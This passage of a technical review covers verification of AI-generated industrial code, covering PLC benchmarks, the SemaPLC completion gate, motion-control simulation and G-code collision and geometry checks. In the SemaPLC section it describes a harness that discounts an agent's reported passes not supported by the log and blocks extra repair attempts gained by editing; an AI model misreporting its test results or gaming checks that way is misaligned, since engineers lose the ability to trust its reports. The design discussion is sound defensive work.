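The program compiles and gives its commands in the intended order. A model checker would find the fault if given the property `raise_lift → holding`, where `holding` is the gripper's sensor, but the engineer has to think of that property first. A simulation needs only the requirement that the part ends up at the top, which comes from the job rather than from how the program works. The fix is to raise the lift when `holding` turns on.

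The simulation reveals this fault only if one of its runs includes a slow gripper. PLCWorld therefore runs each program under several conditions, 473 in total for its 100 tasks. The language model receives the permitted range for each condition but not the values used in the test.

### PLCWorld's tasks and scores

Half of the tasks concern the movement of devices and half the handling of workpieces. They have three levels of difficulty:

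- The 30 easy tasks involve one function, such as pushing a product out of a pocket and retracting the pusher.
- The 40 medium tasks involve several functions of one job, such as preparing a product and timing its transfer into a moving pocket.
- The 30 hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment, such as assembly, inspection, rework and unloading on a single indexing table.

Kim and colleagues studied industrial PLC projects, wiring drawings and equipment manuals to find typical dependencies between operations, then wrote new tasks based on them. Four practitioners reviewed every task description, and the team revised 18 of them.

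A run succeeds if the plant reaches its goal by the deadline and the required events happen in the right order. A program can't pass just by signalling that it has finished. Because a program can finish the job dangerously, the evaluator separately scores safety violations, including conflicting outputs, operation without an interlock and prohibited movements. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the task in 758 runs but broke a safety rule in 71 of them.

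Six models each wrote three programs per task, without tools or feedback. The table pools both kinds of task.

| Model | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Runs whose program passed the format check | Execution Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.96% | 24.51% | 98% | 37.33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 14% | 82% | 30.68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 19% | 72% | 33.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 3% | 92% | 49.50% |
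| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75% | 1% | 65% | 46.86% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 0% | 15% | 87.67% |

GPT-5.5 did as well on medium tasks (84.09 percent) as on easy ones. Its performance fell only on hard tasks, where independent jobs share equipment. Sharing may not fully explain the drop, because hard tasks also have far more signals. The hard device-movement tasks average 128 input and output addresses, compared with nine for the easy ones.

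GPT-5.5's programs also broke safety rules more often on hard tasks. On easy tasks, they broke a safety rule in fewer than 2 percent of runs. On hard tasks, they did so in 65 percent of device-movement runs and 32 percent of workpiece-handling runs.

Most of the programs that missed the deadline seem to have been stuck rather than slow. When Kim and colleagues doubled the time limit, GPT-5.5's overall success rate rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

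### The Execution Gap

The last column of the table measures how often a program passes an earlier check and then goes wrong in the plant:

```
Execution Gap = |A ∩ (F ∪ W)| / |A|
```

Here A is the set of runs whose program passed the check, F is the set of runs that failed the task, and W is the set of runs that broke a safety rule. A run in both F and W counts once.

For GPT-5.5, 1,393 of 1,419 runs had a program that passed. In 289 of these runs, the program failed the task without breaking a safety rule. In 215 it failed the task and broke a rule, and in 16 it completed the task but broke a rule. Together, these 520 runs make up 37.33 percent of the 1,393.

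The check only parses the program and confirms that it has the required structure, uses supported language features, declares the right inputs and outputs, and doesn't write to an input. It doesn't prove anything about behaviour, so the 37 percent is not a failure rate for formally verified code. The check doesn't use an external compiler either, but adding one might not change much. Kim and colleagues also tested an adapted version of AutoPLC, and 452 of its runs used programs that CODESYS had compiled. In 179 of those runs (40 percent), the program still failed the task or broke a safety rule.

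A small gap can also mean that the check stopped many programs before they ran. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a smaller gap than GPT-5.5, but almost a fifth of its runs never started, and its overall success rate was slightly lower.

The success rates are out of date. The GPT-5.5 version in the test dates from April 2026, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, which NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse* (2026) lists among the models that developers use to build simulations. A current model would probably do better than the table suggests, but these results are not enough to estimate how much better it would do on the hard tasks.

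### SemaPLC's completion gate

PLCWorld runs finished programs to score them, while SemaPLC, developed mainly at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, runs programs while they are still being written. A language-model agent writes and repairs the code, but ordinary software around it, which Tu and colleagues call the harness, determines when the work is complete. To check the program, the agent reviews it against the specification, a compiler builds it, and an emulated controller runs it with forced inputs.

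The harness applies these checks in a loop:

1. It runs every check that has no current verdict and looks in the log for evidence of the result. If the agent reports a pass that the log doesn't support, the check counts as not done.
2. If every required check has passed, it delivers the program.
3. Otherwise the agent tries a repair, with at most two repair attempts per check.
4. If the repair changes the program, the harness cancels all earlier verdicts and runs every check again.
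5. If the attempts or the overall budget run out, it reports the task as incomplete.

A small edit, for example to an initial value, can affect several checks at once, so the harness cancels every verdict after an edit instead of relying on the agent's judgment of which checks were affected. The count of repair attempts carries over, so the agent can't get extra attempts by editing the program.

Before delivery, the harness checks that the file's hash (see the section on checkpoints) matches that of the version that last compiled. It also checks that the log contains a test run with forced inputs. That run uses a separate copy of the program with added test access, so the tested program differs slightly from the delivered one.

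One task, from a coking refinery, shows why running the code matters. The program must use a setpoint of 500 when flow is low and 2,500 when a transmitter fails. If both happen at once, the transmitter fault takes priority. LLM4PLC and AutoPLC produced programs that did not compile. The Agents4PLC program compiled, but it made its assignments in the wrong order. In simplified form:

```
IF transmitter_fault THEN setpoint := 2500; END_IF;
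IF low_flow THEN setpoint := 500; END_IF;
```

When both conditions are true, the second line overwrites the first and the setpoint becomes 500. Testing each condition separately would not reveal this.

An early SemaPLC draft also compiled but had a different bug, using one setpoint for both conditions. In the runtime test, the harness forced the low-flow condition, read a setpoint of 2,500 instead of 500 and sent the draft back. The agent changed how the program selects the setpoint, and the new version gave the right value in the low-flow and fault tests.

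### What each of SemaPLC's checks adds

Tu and colleagues measured the effect of the checks on 65 tasks in which a model adds a section of logic to an existing plant project. Their dynamic score, from 0 to 100, compares the model's program with a hidden reference program. Both run with the same inputs in up to six scenarios, and an output earns credit only if all its sampled values match the reference. A program that doesn't compile or run scores zero. Alarm and fault outputs don't count.

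With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the team added the checks one at a time:

| Checks in the loop | Programs that compile | Dynamic score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.1 | 34,000 |
| Specification review | 70.8% | 30.3 | 60,000 |
| Review and compilation | 83.1% | 43.7 | 74,000 |
| Review, compilation and runtime tests | 84.6% | 54.1 | 129,000 |

Compilation brought the largest gain, partly because programs that had scored zero could now run. The runtime tests raised the score by 10.4 points but hardly changed the share of programs that compiled, so most of that gain must come from better behaviour. They also accounted for more than half of the extra tokens. The experiment used one model and added the checks in one order, so the gains might divide differently with another model or order.

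Across seven models, SemaPLC had a mean dynamic score of 52.2, and the next best, AutoPLC, had 31.4. SemaPLC also had the highest mean verified-pass rate on the 117 separate tasks described in the section on proofs, at 72.6 percent under the lenient 80 percent threshold.

### Two studies that disagree

Kim and colleagues tested adapted versions of SemaPLC, AutoPLC, Agents4PLC and LLM4PLC in PLCWorld, all with GPT-5.5, and found no consistent gain from any of them. This seems to contradict the SemaPLC study, in which SemaPLC beat the other three with every model. The table lists the GPT-5.5 results from both studies. Its two columns measure different things, so only the order within each column is comparable.

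| Method, with GPT-5.5 | Dynamic score in the SemaPLC study | Task success in PLCWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Not reported | 61.1% |
| LLM4PLC | 54.5 | 57.9% |
| Agents4PLC | 63.6 | 52.9% |
| AutoPLC | 61.1 | 63.0% |
| SemaPLC | 65.4 | 55.4% |

The results conflict much less when the comparison is limited to GPT-5.5. SemaPLC's large average lead comes from weaker models. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored 54.1 and the next best method scored 28.3, but with GPT-5.5 it led Agents4PLC by less than two points. Tu and colleagues did not measure how much scores vary between repeated runs, and they treat small margins as only descriptive.

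The PLCWorld differences are uncertain too. SemaPLC's success rate was 5.7 points below that of the model alone, with a 95 percent interval from 13.9 points below to 2.2 points above. The intervals for the other three methods also include zero. When Kim and colleagues used the average of three GPT-5.5 runs as the baseline instead, SemaPLC and Agents4PLC were clearly worse than the model alone.

The tasks probably explain some of what remains. SemaPLC looks up declarations and interfaces in an existing project before writing anything, which helps when new logic has to fit in. A PLCWorld task requires one complete program and supplies the full list of signals, so SemaPLC has no existing project to search. The PLCWorld versions are also adaptations with their own budgets, and each ran only once per task. The team had to reconstruct Agents4PLC from its paper because the released code was incomplete.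 The results are therefore weak evidence of how the original tools perform in the projects they were built for.

The most important difference for a checkpoint is that SemaPLC tests a program without a plant. In PLCWorld, SemaPLC's own checks passed the programs for 89 of the 100 tasks, but those programs completed the job in only 242 of 414 runs (58 percent) and broke a safety rule in 81. The agent derives the test inputs and expected outputs from the same description it programs from, so a program based on a misreading can pass the test, just as it can pass a check against a generated property. Forced inputs also hide timing faults like the one in the lift program, because a forced sensor turns on when the test script sets it, however long the gripper would really take.

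Chen and colleagues tested a reconstruction of SemaPLC with the older GPT-4o. It produced a correct program for 46 percent of their 301 tasks, against 73 percent for GPT-4o alone. This comparison is probably unfair to SemaPLC, because they limited the reconstruction to 12 model calls per task, and SemaPLC used a median of 18 calls in a sample of 18 PLCWorld tasks.

The figures for the gate are more useful. It accepted 75 programs, of which 69 were correct. SemaPLC wrote another 69 correct programs that the gate did not accept, because it had rejected 42 and had no current verdict on the other 27. The gate therefore let through only six faulty programs but held back half of the correct ones. Holding back correct programs is safer than accepting faulty ones, but engineers who lose half their correct programs will be tempted to bypass the gate. The test tasks were short, usually about 30 lines,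 and did not include a plant.

Together, the three studies suggest that runtime tests with forced inputs improve the code of weaker models and catch real faults, but passing them is poor evidence that a machine will finish its job. None of the studies tested whether feedback from a simulated plant helps a model write better programs. Kim and colleagues used the plant only to score finished programs.

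### Virtual commissioning

Engineers already use closed-loop simulation for programs that people write. During commissioning, they first run a new machine under its control program and fix what goes wrong. In virtual commissioning, they do part of this work earlier by connecting the program to a computer model of the machine.

Kim and colleagues cite products from Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric. The Siemens set divides the work among three tools: PLCSIM Advanced emulates the controller, SIMIT simulates the drives and sensors, and NX Mechatronics Concept Designer simulates the moving parts. Rockwell's Logix Echo and Emulate3D, which its Conductor agents can use, divide the work similarly. PLCWorld differs from these products mainly in having fixed tasks and scoring rules, so it can be used to compare language models. A virtual commissioning model represents one machine, so it's more useful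 to the factory that will run the program.

Simulation is also a natural checkpoint. If mechanical engineers have built the model of the machine from their own drawings, a language model's misreading of the request can't affect it. The gripper program that waited for `X22` would stall in such a simulation, and the factory could refuse to deploy it. In *Before The Robot Arrives*, Saifoulline (2026) says AI agents at this stage should help engineers find out what could go wrong before installation, but should not approve the automation themselves.

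A simulated machine is no longer an independent check if a language model builds it too. NVIDIA describes developers who tell AI agents in plain language to assemble simulations, then review the results. Suppose the same agent writes the gripper program and the simulated receiver, and wrongly takes `X22` to mean "ready" in both. The simulated receiver would switch `X22` on before the gripper opened, the program would release the part, and the test would pass. Someone therefore has to compare the simulated sensors with the real ones.

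Robot programs also need simulation, because code that passes a structural check can still send the arm to a position it can't reach or fail to release a part. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a system that runs generated code in RobotStudio, a simulator for ABB robots, and uses the results to correct the code. RobotStudio gives the language model the controller's state, event logs, signals and the objects in the scene, which is much more information than a compiler's error message contains.

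### MCCoder

Programs for motion control, the coordinated movement of servo axes, can also be simulated before they run on the machine. In *MCCoder*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had language models write Python programs that call a commercial motion library with more than 1,000 functions. The library's controller runs on an ordinary PC and has two engines, one that simulates the axes and one that sends commands to the real machine. Each program runs in the simulation engine first.

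If the simulation returns an error, MCCoder looks up the relevant documentation and asks the language model for a correction, typically up to three times. With GPT-4o, about three quarters of the errors were wrong arguments to existing functions. Once a program runs without errors, the engine supplies a log of every axis and signal at one-millisecond intervals. A 3D view of the machine warns of possible collisions.

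Li and colleagues tested this on 186 tasks. An easy task moves a single axis to a given position, while a harder one starts an axis when another is a certain distance from its target. They compared each program's log with a correct program's log, first by the final positions alone and then by the whole path.

| DeepSeek-V3 | Right final positions | Right path |
|---|---|---|
| With documentation and examples only | 65% | 53% |
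| With MCCoder | 82% | 66% |

The models in this test are old, but the difference between the columns is still instructive. With MCCoder, about one program in six reached the right final positions by a path that did not match. That may be harmless when an axis only has to reach a position, but on a machine tool the wrong path can cut into the part or hit a clamp.

The automatic repair loop can't correct such a program, because it responds only to error messages and a wrong path doesn't produce one. A person has to notice the problem in the log, the plots or the 3D view. A new task also has no correct program to compare with, so the person has to know what the motion should look like.

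### What the simulated plant leaves out

Passing in simulation shows only that a program works on a simplified machine. PLCWorld does not model contact forces or deformation. It treats a part as held once the gripper has closed with the part in a suitable position, but a real part may slip if it is oily or bend if it is soft. Kim and colleagues have not compared their plant models with measurements from physical equipment, so nobody knows how often a program that succeeds in PLCWorld would fail on real equipment for reasons like these.

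Wear can move a machine outside the conditions that were simulated. Suppose the specification gives the gripper at most 200 milliseconds, and an engineer fixes the lift program by lengthening the wait to 220. This timed version passes the simulation, as does the version that waits for the `holding` sensor. After a year of use, the real gripper may need 240 milliseconds. The timed version will then leave the part behind again, while the sensor version keeps working. To tell them apart in simulation, a tester has to try a gripper slower than the specification allows.

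In the sensor version, the lift never rises if the `holding` sensor fails and stays off. If the sensor sticks on, the lift rises at once, with or without the part. A simulation reveals these problems only if somebody has thought of the fault and added it to the plant model. Engineers can build a list of such faults from maintenance records, but the simulation will not test faults that are missing from the list.

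Timing may also differ. Tu and colleagues say that a different scan time, delays in reading and writing signals, or another vendor's tools require new tests. They leave final acceptance to tests on the specific plant and commissioning led by engineers.

Simulated runs are also short. In one of PLCWorld's gripping tasks, each run lasts 1,600 scans of 10 milliseconds, or 16 seconds. A 16-bit counter that adds 1 every second overflows after about nine hours, so a fault that depends on the overflow would never appear in one. A model checker that covers every reachable state would find the fault, if someone has written a property that the overflow violates. A rule that must hold in every scan, such as the interlock between forward and reverse, therefore needs a proof. Whether the part reaches the receiver is easier to test in a simulated plant, because the answer depends on equipment that the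 program doesn't describe.

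## Checking cutting paths for collisions and wrong geometry

Unlike a PLC program, G-code without branches commands a single path, so one simulated run covers all of it. A checker can test three things about that path.

| Question | What the checker compares | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool hit anything? | The space the tool and its holder pass through, with the clamps, vise and machine | The holder strikes a clamp |
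| Does the cut leave the right shape? | The remaining material, with the part model | A pocket is 2 mm too wide |
| Are the forces and speeds safe? | Feed, depth, width and spindle speed, with the limits of the cutter, material and machine | The feed is ten times too high |

A program can pass on two of these questions and fail on the third. In the five-line program from the first section, `G1 Z-0.1 F18.` feeds the tool to cutting depth. If someone types `F180.` instead, the path stays the same, so a check of collisions and shape finds nothing, but the cutter enters the material ten times as fast. Similarly, a geometric simulation shows the correct part after a rapid move through material that the program was going to remove anyway, but on the machine that move would probably break the cutter.

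### Swept volume and material removal

The swept volume of a move is the space the cutter passes through. If a flat cutter 10 mm wide moves 40 mm in a straight line at a depth of 5 mm, it sweeps a slot 10 mm wide and 50 mm long with rounded ends, which has a volume of about 2,390 cubic millimetres.

A simulator reports a collision if this volume overlaps a clamp. It also subtracts each move's volume from the stock, in program order, and compares what remains with the part model. Another pass can remove leftover material, called excess, but can't repair a cut into the part itself, called a gouge.

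Simulators have to approximate. Many divide the stock into small cubes or columns, so they cannot detect errors smaller than one of these. A simulator that tests the tool's position only at intervals, instead of checking the whole volume it sweeps through, can also miss a brief contact. At 1,000 inches per minute, a tool moves 4.2 mm in 10 milliseconds, far enough to graze the corner of a clamp between two tests.

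*MillBill* (2026), a machining agent described later in this section, keeps only the list of cutter moves and asks whether a given point of material survives them. A straight move removes the point *p* if this condition holds for some *t* between 0 (the start of the move) and 1 (the end):

```
d(t) ≤ R   and   p_z ≥ c_z(t) + η(d(t))
```

Here *d* is the horizontal distance from the point to the cutter's axis, *R* is the cutter's radius, *p_z* is the height of the point and *c_z* is the height of the tip. The function η gives the height of the cutting edge above the tip at that distance, which is zero for a flat cutter. For a ball-shaped cutter with a radius of 5 mm, η is 1 mm at a distance of 3 mm, so a point there remains if it is less than 1 mm above the tip.

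Forces need a separate calculation. *MillBill* estimates the power that a cut needs, in kilowatts:

```
power = depth × width × feed × k / 60,000,000
```

Depth and width are in millimetres, and feed is in millimetres per minute. The factor *k* is the force needed per square millimetre of chip. With a *k* of 2,000, a plausible value for steel, a cut 10 mm deep and 10 mm wide at 1,000 mm per minute needs 3.3 kilowatts. At ten times the feed, it would need up to 33 kilowatts. The true figure would be lower because *k* falls as chips get thicker, but it would still exceed the 11 kilowatts of the machine that MillBill assumes.

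Machine shops already use commercial simulators for much of this work. VERICUT, for example, reads the finished G-code and moves a model of the whole machine, including the spindle, tool holder, table and clamps. It reports collisions and compares the cut stock with the design. CAM software has a simulator too, but it often shows the planned path before the post-processor has translated it into G-code, and so misses any mistakes in the translation.

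### The right program with the wrong tool

Even a simulator that models the whole machine needs data about what is in it. For example, an operator may set the work offset so that Z0 puts the end of the spindle level with the top of the part. If the tool sticks out of the spindle by 120 mm, the spindle has to stop at Z125 to bring the tip to 5 mm above the part. `G43 H1` adds the 120 mm from the tool table.

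| Program | Length in the table | Tool in the spindle | Spindle goes to | Tip goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `G43 H1`, then `G0 Z5` | 120 mm | 120 mm | Z125 | Z5 |
| `G0 Z5` with no length offset | 120 mm | 120 mm | Z5 | Z-115 |
| `G43 H1`, then `G0 Z5` | 120 mm | 140 mm | Z125 | Z-15 |

Without the offset, the controller sends the tool tip 115 mm below the top of the part at full rapid speed. This is the worse crash, but a short script can easily prevent it by tracing the modal state and rejecting any program that, after a tool change, moves in Z with no length offset active.

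In the last row, someone has loaded a 140 mm tool but left its length in the tool table at 120 mm. The tip goes to 15 mm below the surface, and every later cut would be 20 mm too deep. The program is identical to the correct one in the first row, so nobody can find the fault by reading it. A simulation that uses the 120 mm length will also pass it. An operator can catch the fault only by measuring the tool in the spindle and comparing its length with the tool table, or by noticing it during a cautious first cut.

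The program leaves a clearance *d* of 5 mm, but the setup error *e* is 20 mm, so it breaks the earlier rule that *d* must exceed *e*. No proof about the program's text changes that, and the same limit applies to all the formal methods below.

### Formal definitions of G-code

A checker can also misinterpret a G-code command and check a path that the machine will not follow. A formal semantics reduces this risk by defining exactly what each command does.

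For 3D printing, He and colleagues define a program's meaning as the nozzle's position plus a set of cuboids representing the plastic laid down so far. `G0` changes only the position, while `G1` also adds a cuboid that is as wide as the nozzle, as high as the layer, and one nozzle width longer than the move. For example, a 10 mm line from a 0.4 mm nozzle in a 0.2 mm layer becomes a cuboid of 10.4 by 0.4 by 0.2 mm.

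Their tool GlitchFinder uses these cuboids to look for bad spots in a print. It relies on the fact that a part's shape should not depend on which way up the slicer processes it:

1. GlitchFinder slices the model and reconstructs the cuboids from the G-code.
2. It turns the model by 90 degrees, slices it again and reconstructs that version too.
3. It turns the second version back and compares the two.

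Subtracting one set of cuboids from the other was too slow for large models, so GlitchFinder fills each cuboid with evenly spaced points. With a spacing of 0.1 mm, the cuboid above gets 105 × 5 × 3 = 1,575 points. The tool then divides space into small boxes, measures how far apart the two sets of points are in each box, and colours the boxes with the largest distances dark red on a heatmap.

He and colleagues tested this on 50 models that users had reported as failing to slice properly. The heatmaps marked the problem area in all 50. In 33 models the surface had gaps, in 12 some features were too small, and in 5 part of the surface was inside out. Checking the G-code is especially useful for small features, because whether a wall is too thin depends on the nozzle and the slicer's settings. Analysis took 3 to 34 minutes per model, usually less than the print would take.

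GlitchFinder's heatmap always has a darkest region, even for a good model. On six models without errors, the dark areas were only rounding effects, for example around the edge of a hole. To tell a real fault from a rounding effect, the user has to look at a graph of all the distances, where a fault appears as a few extreme values. GlitchFinder therefore helps a person find faults, but it does not give a pass or fail by itself.

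The rotation test needs no specification, so there is no risk of misreading one. But it can't find design mistakes, because a misplaced hole is still misplaced after the part is rotated. The formal rules also ignore how much filament a move extrudes, so under them a program that extrudes half the plastic has the same meaning as the correct one.

GlitchFinder can also compare two G-code programs for the same model. Two popular slicers, Cura and PrusaSlicer, gave visibly different results on 40 of 52 mostly faulty models, and neither was consistently better. He and colleagues also tested two mesh repair tools on 37 faulty models. MeshLab fully fixed two and introduced new slicing defects in four, while Meshmixer fully fixed three and introduced new defects in 14. G-code is therefore worth checking again after any automatic repair. GlitchFinder could probably also compare a file edited by a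 language model with the slicer's original, but He and colleagues did not try this.

GlitchFinder's semantics exists on paper and in about 1,200 lines of Python, and either could contain mistakes. A mechanised semantics is written in a proof tool, so a computer checks the reasoning about it. According to He and colleagues, Tekriwal and Sottile (2025) produced the first mechanised semantics for a subset of G-code, along with an interpreter that they verified in the proof tools Why3 and Rocq. A checker built on such an interpreter would be much less likely to misread a command the way the first version of ESBMC-PLC misread ladder files. The guarantee covers only the dialect that the semantics describes, so a controller that treats `G43` without an H number differently would need its own definition.

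### Separation logic for machine tools

Lee (2026), in *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs*, tries to prove that a tool hits nothing. Separation logic was invented to prove that two parts of a software program do not interfere with each other's memory. Its central operator, `*`, joins two statements into one that is true only if they concern separate parts of memory.

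Lee divides the machine's workspace into a grid and treats each cell as a piece of memory with one owner: the tool, the environment (such as clamps), the stock or empty space. A move must assign the tool every cell in its path. If one of those cells already belongs to a clamp, the `*` statement is false and the proof fails.

A `G1` cut may claim both empty cells and stock cells, and the stock cells become empty, while a `G0` rapid may claim only empty cells. For rapids, Lee also claims the whole rectangular box between the start and end of the move. The box contains both the straight path and the bent one that some machines take, so the proof holds on either kind of machine. However, this also means rejecting a rapid when a clamp is in a corner of the box that the tool wouldn't enter.

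Lee's example has a single axis with eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. The stock occupies cells 4 to 6, and a clamp occupies cells 8 and 9.

| Command | Cells claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `G0 X3` | 1 to 3 | Accepted, all empty |
| `G1 X6` | 4 to 6 | Accepted, removes the stock |
| `G0 X9` | 7 to 9 | Rejected, the clamp owns 8 and 9 |

Lee contrasts this with simulation, which he says gives confidence rather than proof. For G-code without branches, I think the difference is smaller than that suggests, because there is only one path to test. Both methods compute the swept volume and check whether it overlaps the clamps. A simulator that rounds every shape outwards gives much the same guarantee. Separation logic offers more when several tools share a workspace. Lee describes a hand-off zone that a tool can enter only while it has exclusive ownership, and must leave empty before another tool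 can enter.

The grid can also get very large. A workspace of 600 by 400 by 450 mm has 108 million cells at a resolution of 1 mm and 108 billion at 0.1 mm. Lee lists this growth as a problem for future work.

### How padding rejects a safe cut

Machines do not follow their commanded path perfectly, and cutters bend under load. To allow for this, Lee enlarges the tool by a fixed margin before the proof. If the real tool deviates by less than the margin, the proof for the enlarged tool also covers it.

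Suppose the margin is 2 mm and a cutter passes a clamp with 1.5 mm to spare. Enlarging the cutter by the margin makes it overlap the clamp by 0.5 mm, so the proof fails. The pass is still safe if the machine is accurate to 0.1 mm with that cutter on that day.

*Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, Lee's companion paper, makes such rejections more likely by enlarging the clamps as well as the tool. With a 2 mm margin on each, the check rejects a path that clears a clamp by 3 mm, even if the machine's total error never exceeds 2 mm. The paper describes its feedback as free of false positives, but this is true only for the enlarged shapes.

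A false rejection is safer than a missed collision, and an engineer can review and approve a close pass. False rejections matter more in the automatic loop that the companion paper proposes, where a language model writes the G-code and the prover checks it. When a proof fails, the system computes the smallest box that contains all the disputed cells and sends it back to the model. A sample message includes the faulty line, the box (X 45 to 55, Y 45 to 55, Z -10 to 0), and an instruction to keep the tool out of it, perhaps by raising the tool first.

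This message is much more specific than "collision detected", and it may well help. But if the cut beside the clamp was safe and necessary, a language model that follows the message will leave unwanted material on the part. The loop ends when the prover finds no collision, and the prover has no description of the finished part to check against. A program that never moves the tool would therefore pass, and so would one that cuts away the whole block, since `G1` is allowed to remove any stock cell.

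Neither paper tests the method on a machining job. The first works through its small examples by hand and reports no implementation. The second runs only the step that extracts geometry from a CAD file, on a NIST test part with 139 surfaces. The output lists a cylinder's position and radius but not whether it is a clamp or a hole, so someone still has to identify the clamps. Lee leaves experiments with the full loop to future work, so there is no evidence yet on how often a language model corrects its path after receiving a box, or how many safe programs the padding rejects.

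### GLLM

The generator in Lee's proposed loop comes from Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert (2025), in *GLLM*, one of the first systems to turn plain-language requests into G-code and check the result automatically. A language model extracts the dimensions, depth and path from the request, and the user confirms a 2D drawing of the path. The model then writes the program, which goes through a series of checks:

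- Every command has to appear in a list of known commands.
- No code may follow `M30`, which ends the program.
- No rapid move may occur while the tool is cutting.
- In drilling jobs, the tool may not move sideways below a safe height.
- The path has to match the one the user confirmed, within a tolerance.

If a check fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

The user's confirmation makes the last check partly independent of the model, but the comparison itself is weak. GLLM uses the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. It computes this from the X and Y coordinates alone, so a pocket 10 mm deep matches one 1 mm deep.

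The check may also ignore the order of the points. For a square with corners at (0, 0), (40, 0), (40, 40) and (0, 40), a program that visits (0, 0), (40, 40), (40, 0) and (0, 40) in that order cuts across the middle twice. If the check compares only the programmed points, as the published algorithm appears to, the distance is zero and the program passes.

GLLM also doesn't model the stock or the clamps. It uses commands, such as those that start the spindle and the feed, to infer whether the tool is cutting.

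Abdelaal and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-3.5, on six tasks such as milling a hexagon and drilling a grid of holes. When the models received the extracted parameters in a fixed format, they succeeded every time on most tasks. Success meant passing the same GLLM checks that had guided the models, so the result shows that the loop works but not that the parts would be correct. LLM4PLC's compilation rate has the same limitation.

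The models are now very old, and those used in the ChatGPT experiment on a milled part, covered with the documented failures, are of similar age. The more lasting limitation is that comparing lines on a drawing cannot replace simulating the material.

### CNCGEN

The order of cuts matters because each cut changes the stock for the next. If two pockets overlap, machining the first removes some of the material in the second, so the second path should skip that material.

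*CNCGEN* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a neural network that is trained on machining data and is not a language model. It predicts a sequence of operations from a CAD model, with a toolpath for each, and updates its estimate of the remaining stock after every step. A post-processor still has to turn the resulting paths and cutting parameters into G-code.

The training data consists of about 50,000 synthetic machining jobs. Zhou and colleagues also collected 800 records from real machines for testing. Their main measure, removal F1, combines the share of the removed material that was meant to be removed with the share of the intended material that was actually removed. It equals 1 when the cut removes all of the intended material and nothing else.

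| | Synthetic parts | Real parts |
|---|---|---|
| Removal F1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Material left that should have gone | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Part material wrongly removed | 0.8% | 1.3% |

The most useful experiment for designing checks removed the stock information from the toolpath generator. The network still predicted the full sequence of operations correctly in 82.6 percent of cases, down from 82.9 percent, but removal F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.31. Checking only the list of operations would have shown almost no difference between the two versions.

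The overlap between the finished shape and the target can be high even when much of the unwanted material remains, because most of the block usually belongs to the finished part. One comparison system scored 0.93 out of 1 on this measure, although it had left 60 percent of the unwanted material in place. If a pocket takes up 4 percent of the block, a program that cuts nothing scores 0.96. The synthetic jobs needed only 0.95 to enter the training set, so the threshold excluded little for parts with very small features.

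CNCGEN uses a fast neural approximation of its material-removal test to give feedback during training, then uses the slower test to score the results. It doesn't use either test to block unsafe cutting paths before machining. The approximation found 89 percent of the risky steps in held-out data. That is good enough for training, but a safety check based on it would miss about one risky step in nine. The slower test is more reliable, but its 4 mm grid is far too coarse to show that a part meets an ordinary machining tolerance. Neither test checks fixtures or cutting forces.

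### MillBill

*MillBill* gives a language model even less to calculate. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, is an open one that a company can run on its own computers. Conventional software does everything that involves coordinates:

1. The software identifies holes, pockets and other features in the CAD model and chooses the sides from which to machine the part.
2. It drafts a standard plan with operations, tools and cutting parameters.
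3. The language model revises the plan. It can use only tools from the library, and the software limits speeds and feeds to what the machine allows.
4. The software writes the toolpaths and the G-code, then simulates the G-code with the swept-volume test described above.
5. It traces each error to a feature and an operation, corrects some errors itself, and reports the others to the model, which can change the plan.

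The loop produces at most three versions for each side of the part and keeps the best.

To score a program, the simulator checks 600,000 points on the surface of the finished part. With a tolerance of 0.1 mm, it looks for material at four distances up to 0.1 mm outside the surface and four inside. A point counts as excess if there is material at all four outer positions, and as gouged if there is none at any of the four inner ones. The table gives the averages for 100 parts from a public CAD library.

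| Method | Surface within 0.1 mm | Surface gouged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B writes its own geometry code and G-code | 7.9% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 does the same | 83.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra does the same | 94.3% | 1.5% |
| MillBill's software with the standard plan, no language model | 97.0% | 0.8% |
| MillBill with Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 0.5% |

Qwen did far better when it shared the work with conventional software. When it wrote its own code, the result was worse than leaving the stock uncut, even after two rounds of feedback from the simulator. Almost all of the improvement came from the conventional software, which reached 97.0 percent without any language model. The model's revisions improved 43 parts and made 23 worse.

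MillBill's lead over GPT-6 Astra is less certain. Astra got no feedback on its programs and had a budget of two dollars per part. Before any revision, MillBill's programs averaged 95.6 percent, only 1.3 points above Astra's. At a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm, Astra was ahead, with 90.2 percent against 89.3.

The models that wrote their own code, including Astra, went wrong mainly in tool offsets and in converting coordinates for cuts from the side. On one part that needed six setups, Astra got 1.1 percent of the surface right and MillBill got 94.2 percent. That part accounts for almost a third of the gap between their averages. A strong model that writes its own geometry code may therefore get most parts nearly all right but a few nearly all wrong, so checking every program matters more than the average suggests.

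### What MillBill's simulation accepts

An average of 97.4 percent does not show how many parts would be accepted, because a customer normally expects every surface to be within tolerance, and a part with 2 percent of its surface gouged is scrap. The deepest gouge on each part averaged 19.4 mm for MillBill, which is close to the 20 mm limit of the measurement and deeper than for Astra. Some of this depth is probably a measurement artefact. Near an edge, a probe that goes straight in from one face runs just beneath the adjacent face, so a thin shaving off the adjacent face registers as a deep hole. At a checkpoint, those points would still have to be investigated rather than averaged with the rest of the surface.

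MillBill also produced a program for every part, including one with excess material on 35.5 percent of its surface. To use it as a check, a workshop would have to add a threshold and block every program below it.

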